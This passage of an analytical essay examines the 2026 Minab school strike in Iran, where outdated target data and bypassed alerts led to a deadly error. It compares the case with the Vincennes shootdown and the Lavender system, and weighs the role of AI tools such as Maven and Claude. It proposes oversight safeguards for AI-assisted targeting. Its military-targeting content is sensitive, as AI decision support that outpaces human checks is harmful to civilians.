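The school building had once belonged to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard navy. According to The Washington Post's analysis of satellite images, a wall had separated it from the base since 2015, it had its own entrances by early 2016, and a play area was visible by 2017. The New York Times (2026) found that the watchtowers were gone, a sports field had been painted on the asphalt, and the walls had been painted blue and pink. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, puts it at no fewer than 157, and Iranian state media reported 182.

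In March, people briefed on a preliminary military inquiry told The New York Times that the United States was responsible. Officers at US Central Command, which was running the war, had produced the coordinates from outdated DIA data that still labeled the school a military target. Those officers were responsible for checking the DIA's data. Intelligence officers are supposed to update old data with recent satellite imagery, but the investigators did not yet know why nobody had done so.

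Later reports describe two warnings, the first of which was specific to the building. According to The Decoder, a technology news site summarizing the Los Angeles Times, an analyst noticed in 2019 that the building had changed but recorded this in a tool with no link to the official target database. Reviewers later checked the building several times without updating the database. In a letter to the defense secretary, US senator Kaine (2026) complained that the military had kept revalidating the school as a target.

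The other warning was a general one to re-verify old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that the platform for developing targets contained alerts to do this, and that senior officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). A CNN report carried by KEYT, a Californian television station, attributes the decision to senior commanders who were rushing to provide targets at the start of the war. If both accounts are right, the people who needed the analyst's note never received it, but they did receive the alerts and went ahead anyway.

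The age of the imagery does not fully explain the mistake, because the label was probably even more out of date. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The wall, the entrances and the play area were all there by then, so a careful look at the imagery should have raised doubts.

Accounts of AI's role conflict. O'Connor mentions reports that blamed an over-reliance on AI, among other things. Investigators had looked for a fault in AI models and other data tools, but officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. They thought it was a common human error. A former senior defense official told The Washington Post that he would be surprised if the building had not already been on a target list.

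The officials are right that Claude did not create the label, since an analyst had disputed it by 2019, about five years before Claude became part of Maven. The software could still have ranked the school highly, or made it easier to assemble more targets than people had time to check. No published evidence settles whether it did either.

The Pentagon had not released the official findings by 26 November. Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). A US official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of the system. According to Airwars, as of June the United States had not formally admitted harming civilians and had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the naval base. After the Vincennes shootdown,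 by contrast, Fogarty submitted his report in 25 days, and a censored version was public within seven weeks.

In September, a UN fact-finding mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had struck the school and that the strike was a war crime (AsiaOne, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026). Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thought the mission could have made a more convincing case. Responsibility under the laws of war is a separate question from whether software contributed to the error.

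### The chain step by step

| | Vincennes, 1988 | Maven, 2026 | Lavender, as the officers described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes the identity | Sailors, one of them following a standing order | Software or an intelligence agency | Software |
| What it rests on | Live radar, a stray transponder code and an airfield of origin | Stored files, some years old, and newer intelligence | Surveillance records |
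| Time to decide | 3 minutes 40 seconds | Weeks or more for planned targets, much less for new ones | About 20 seconds |
| Cost of a check | A glance at a display | Recent imagery and an analyst's time | A study of the evidence behind the score |
| Number of targets | One aircraft | More than 1,000 in a day | Up to 37,000 names |
| Who can object | Anyone on the circuit | Analysts, lawyers and commanders | The approving officer |

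Rogers believed that his ship was under attack, so waiting might have got his crew killed. The planners of the Minab strike were in no such danger, and their target was a building, which could not move. They might have wanted to hit the whole naval base at once, before anyone there could leave, but they could have left one doubtful building for the next day. The case for checking was therefore much stronger than on the Vincennes, even though the check took longer.

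Striking a thousand targets in 24 hours means one strike every 86 seconds, but that rate is a poor guide to how long anyone studied a target, because planners had chosen many of them in advance. If an analyst needed half an hour to compare a target's file with a recent image, fifty analysts could check 1,000 targets in ten hours, and 13,000 in 13 ten-hour days. The half-hour is an invented figure, and one of The Washington Post's sources thought the volume of targets could have overwhelmed the staff. But The New York Times puts the number of DIA and imagery analysts working with commands like this one in the dozens or even hundreds, so a basic check of the first day's list seems to have been feasible.

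Some checks would have been even easier. The school had a website and had been visible online for years, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Business Standard, *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. Someone who looked up the location could have found the school without access to a satellite.

The number of strikes also affects what error rate is acceptable. If 99.9% of targets were correct, which would be an excellent record for wartime intelligence, 13,000 strikes would still include 13 mistakes. A crew making one decision can give it everyone's attention, but officers approving a long list see mostly correct entries, so they have little reason to expect the next one to be a mistake, such as a school.

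Someone objected in both cases. Rogers heard the officer who thought the aircraft might be commercial, while the analyst's note about the school remained in the wrong tool for nearly seven years. Nobody was required to answer either objection with evidence. Kaine asked the Pentagon how analysts can formally report a doubt about a target and what review must follow.

### "As programmed" and "as designed"

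O'Connor writes that former officials think the AI-supported systems "largely performed their tasks as programmed" in Iran, while the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. This is O'Connor's paraphrase, and the two former officials quoted in the article are more specific.

Steven Feldstein, a former senior State Department official, said militaries use AI targeting systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. Operators then have very little time to confirm that each target is legitimate. Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, said casualties often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". Software that copies existing military practices could make that kind of mistake faster.

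The verdict that Maven performed as programmed has the same weakness as Fogarty's finding that Aegis "functioned as designed", since a system can do what it was designed to do even if the design leaves out something important. If Maven gave a high rank to a building that its data listed as part of a naval base, it was performing as programmed. Feldstein also warned that design flaws can cause outsized problems when machines do so much of the work of combining intelligence.

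Lewis added that militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent civilian harm, so they do not get them. Similarly, according to one engineer, the Navy never asked for Aegis to show altitude trends.

The other half of the verdict, "unable to keep up," fits 1988 only loosely. The fight around GW overloaded him, whereas the load in 2026 came largely from the number of targets, which commanders had set. If CNN's sources are correct, the phrase also seems wrong for Minab, because people had years to correct the file and those who bypassed the alerts chose to do so for speed.

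Lewis thought the most important question was whether anyone checks the results afterwards. After Minab, analysts completed the first two stages of the usual damage assessment within a week. As of early July, though, nobody had ordered the third stage, in which DIA analysts would normally study all the intelligence on a notable strike. CNN's sources said Central Command had also restricted access to the investigators' interviews, which might have helped commanders who were still launching strikes. A US official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the third stage.

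### Labels that show where a claim came from

A source label would link each claim to its evidence. Double counting made the identification on the Vincennes seem certain, and a label naming the single Mode II reading would have given Rogers a better chance of avoiding that error.

The label would have helped less with the false reports that the aircraft was descending. Sailors passed these on by voice, so no display could have traced who had told whom. A strict habit of naming the source, as in "coordinator reports descending, no second reading", might have helped, but the sailors already neglected the standard way of addressing one another on the circuit and would probably have dropped this habit too.

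This safeguard suits current systems better because most of their claims are in writing. A target's file could show that five reviewers had approved it and that all five had used the same picture, so their approvals would count as one piece of evidence about the target. If a language model summarizes the file, the summary would also need to keep the source labels, since a fluent summary can make one report quoted in three places look like three reports.

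But source labels cannot show evidence the system never receives. The Decoder reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative target database, which dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry. In the Minab case, linking the analyst's note to the file would have mattered more than changing how the file was displayed.

### The raw record beside the label

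The most useful change on the Vincennes would have been an arrow on the large screens showing whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. It would have contradicted the report of a dive without anyone having to speak up.

Software could show a building's history by placing images from different years next to its label. At Minab, a reviewer would have seen the wall go up, the watchtowers disappear and the play area appear at a site labelled "naval base", which would probably have exposed the error. Comparing images takes longer than reading an altitude arrow, however, and reviewers working through hundreds of files might learn to click past them. Designers could reduce the load by showing the images only when the software detects that a site has changed since somebody last confirmed its label.

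Showing officers the raw data would help less with Lavender. A person's score is based on a mass of phone and social data, and an officer cannot tell from it at a glance whether a man belongs to an armed group, so seeing it for 20 seconds would help little. With 15 minutes, he might notice that the score rested mainly on a phone that had changed hands, but then the protection would come from the extra time rather than from access to the data.

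### A checker with separate evidence

The confirmation that Crowe later recommended would have taken the Vincennes crew only a few seconds. The crew of the frigate Sides had their own radar but stayed silent, which suggests that an independent checker also needs a duty to report and someone who is obliged to listen.

Whether reviewers work independently matters more than how many there are. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong and one reviewer catches 80% of the errors, leaving two. An equally good second reviewer working from different evidence would catch 80% of those, leaving an average of 0.4 errors per 1,000 targets. A second reviewer who relied on the same outdated file and label would miss the same two errors.

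The reviews of the school since 2019 look like the latter arrangement. A useful checker would have started from other sources, such as public maps, school websites and fresh imagery, and tried to show that the building was civilian. Software could help by comparing a whole target list with public records of schools and clinics. It would miss places with no public record, so the lack of a match should never count as evidence that a building is military.

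Planned strikes allow time for this kind of check. Checking a list that the software updates within minutes would be much harder, unless commanders accept that a target must wait until the checker has finished. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on Maven, told The Washington Post that faster operations require checks and balances to catch mistakes before a strike.

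### Warnings about old data

In 1988, a label showing the age of each piece of data would have cast doubt on the Mode II reading but not on the altitude, because the coordinator's incorrect altitude reports were recent.

The idea seems well suited to stored targets, but CNN reported that the Pentagon's platform already had such alerts. This evidence is secondhand and the official findings remain secret, but it is the closest thing to a field test of this safeguard. It suggests that a warning is not enough when the person who sees it is in a hurry and can dismiss it.

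The number of alerts may have been part of the problem. In Syria in the mid-2010s, target data was sometimes 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder. If the data for most targets on a list is old, most will carry a warning, and an officer who took every warning seriously would have few targets left to approve.

A stronger version would remove a target from the list once its evidence passed a set age, and restore it only when an analyst attached a recent image. The system would have to count that age from the date of the evidence, because if it counted from the last review, each revalidation of the school would have made an old claim look recent. Commanders could still make an exception in an emergency, but they would have to sign for the specific building, which is harder to do casually than bypassing a general alert.

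### Training against automation bias

Policy documents give this remedy the most direct support. Both the Political Declaration on military AI and the May 2025 draft from the UN talks on autonomous weapons call for it, though the declaration is not legally binding.

A sailor on the Vincennes with this training might have doubted the Mode II reading. The training would not have helped with the false report that the aircraft was descending, which the officers heard by word of mouth, and it could have made matters worse if it had encouraged them to distrust their displays.

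Automation bias looks more relevant to the Israeli military's Lavender system than to the Vincennes, because officers who used Lavender described approving its choices almost automatically. But they also knew that it was wrong about one time in ten. If their account is accurate, they had neither the time to investigate its choices nor any requirement to do so, and training on automation bias would not have changed that.

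Minab fits the policy language poorly because the people who approved the strike trusted a label in a database, which resembles automation bias, but reportedly also overrode the computer's warning that the data was old. Analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations, as the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues, but they also need to know when to heed its warnings.

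Exercises could teach reviewers to catch errors by both the software and their colleagues. Trainers could add buildings whose use they know, including schools and clinics, to practice target lists and record how many the trainees approve. In other runs, the software would be right and a confident colleague would be wrong. The results would also give commanders an estimate of how often their reviewers miss an error, which they need before deciding how many targets to strike in a day.

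More countries might adopt such training if the UN talks produced an agreement. The expert group negotiating under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decides by consensus, and its mandate called for a report to the treaty's review conference in 2026. The May 2025 wording was therefore still open to change and not binding. It also concerned weapons that can select and engage a target without human intervention, so it probably would not cover software like Maven, which recommends targets for human approval. Yet *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control.
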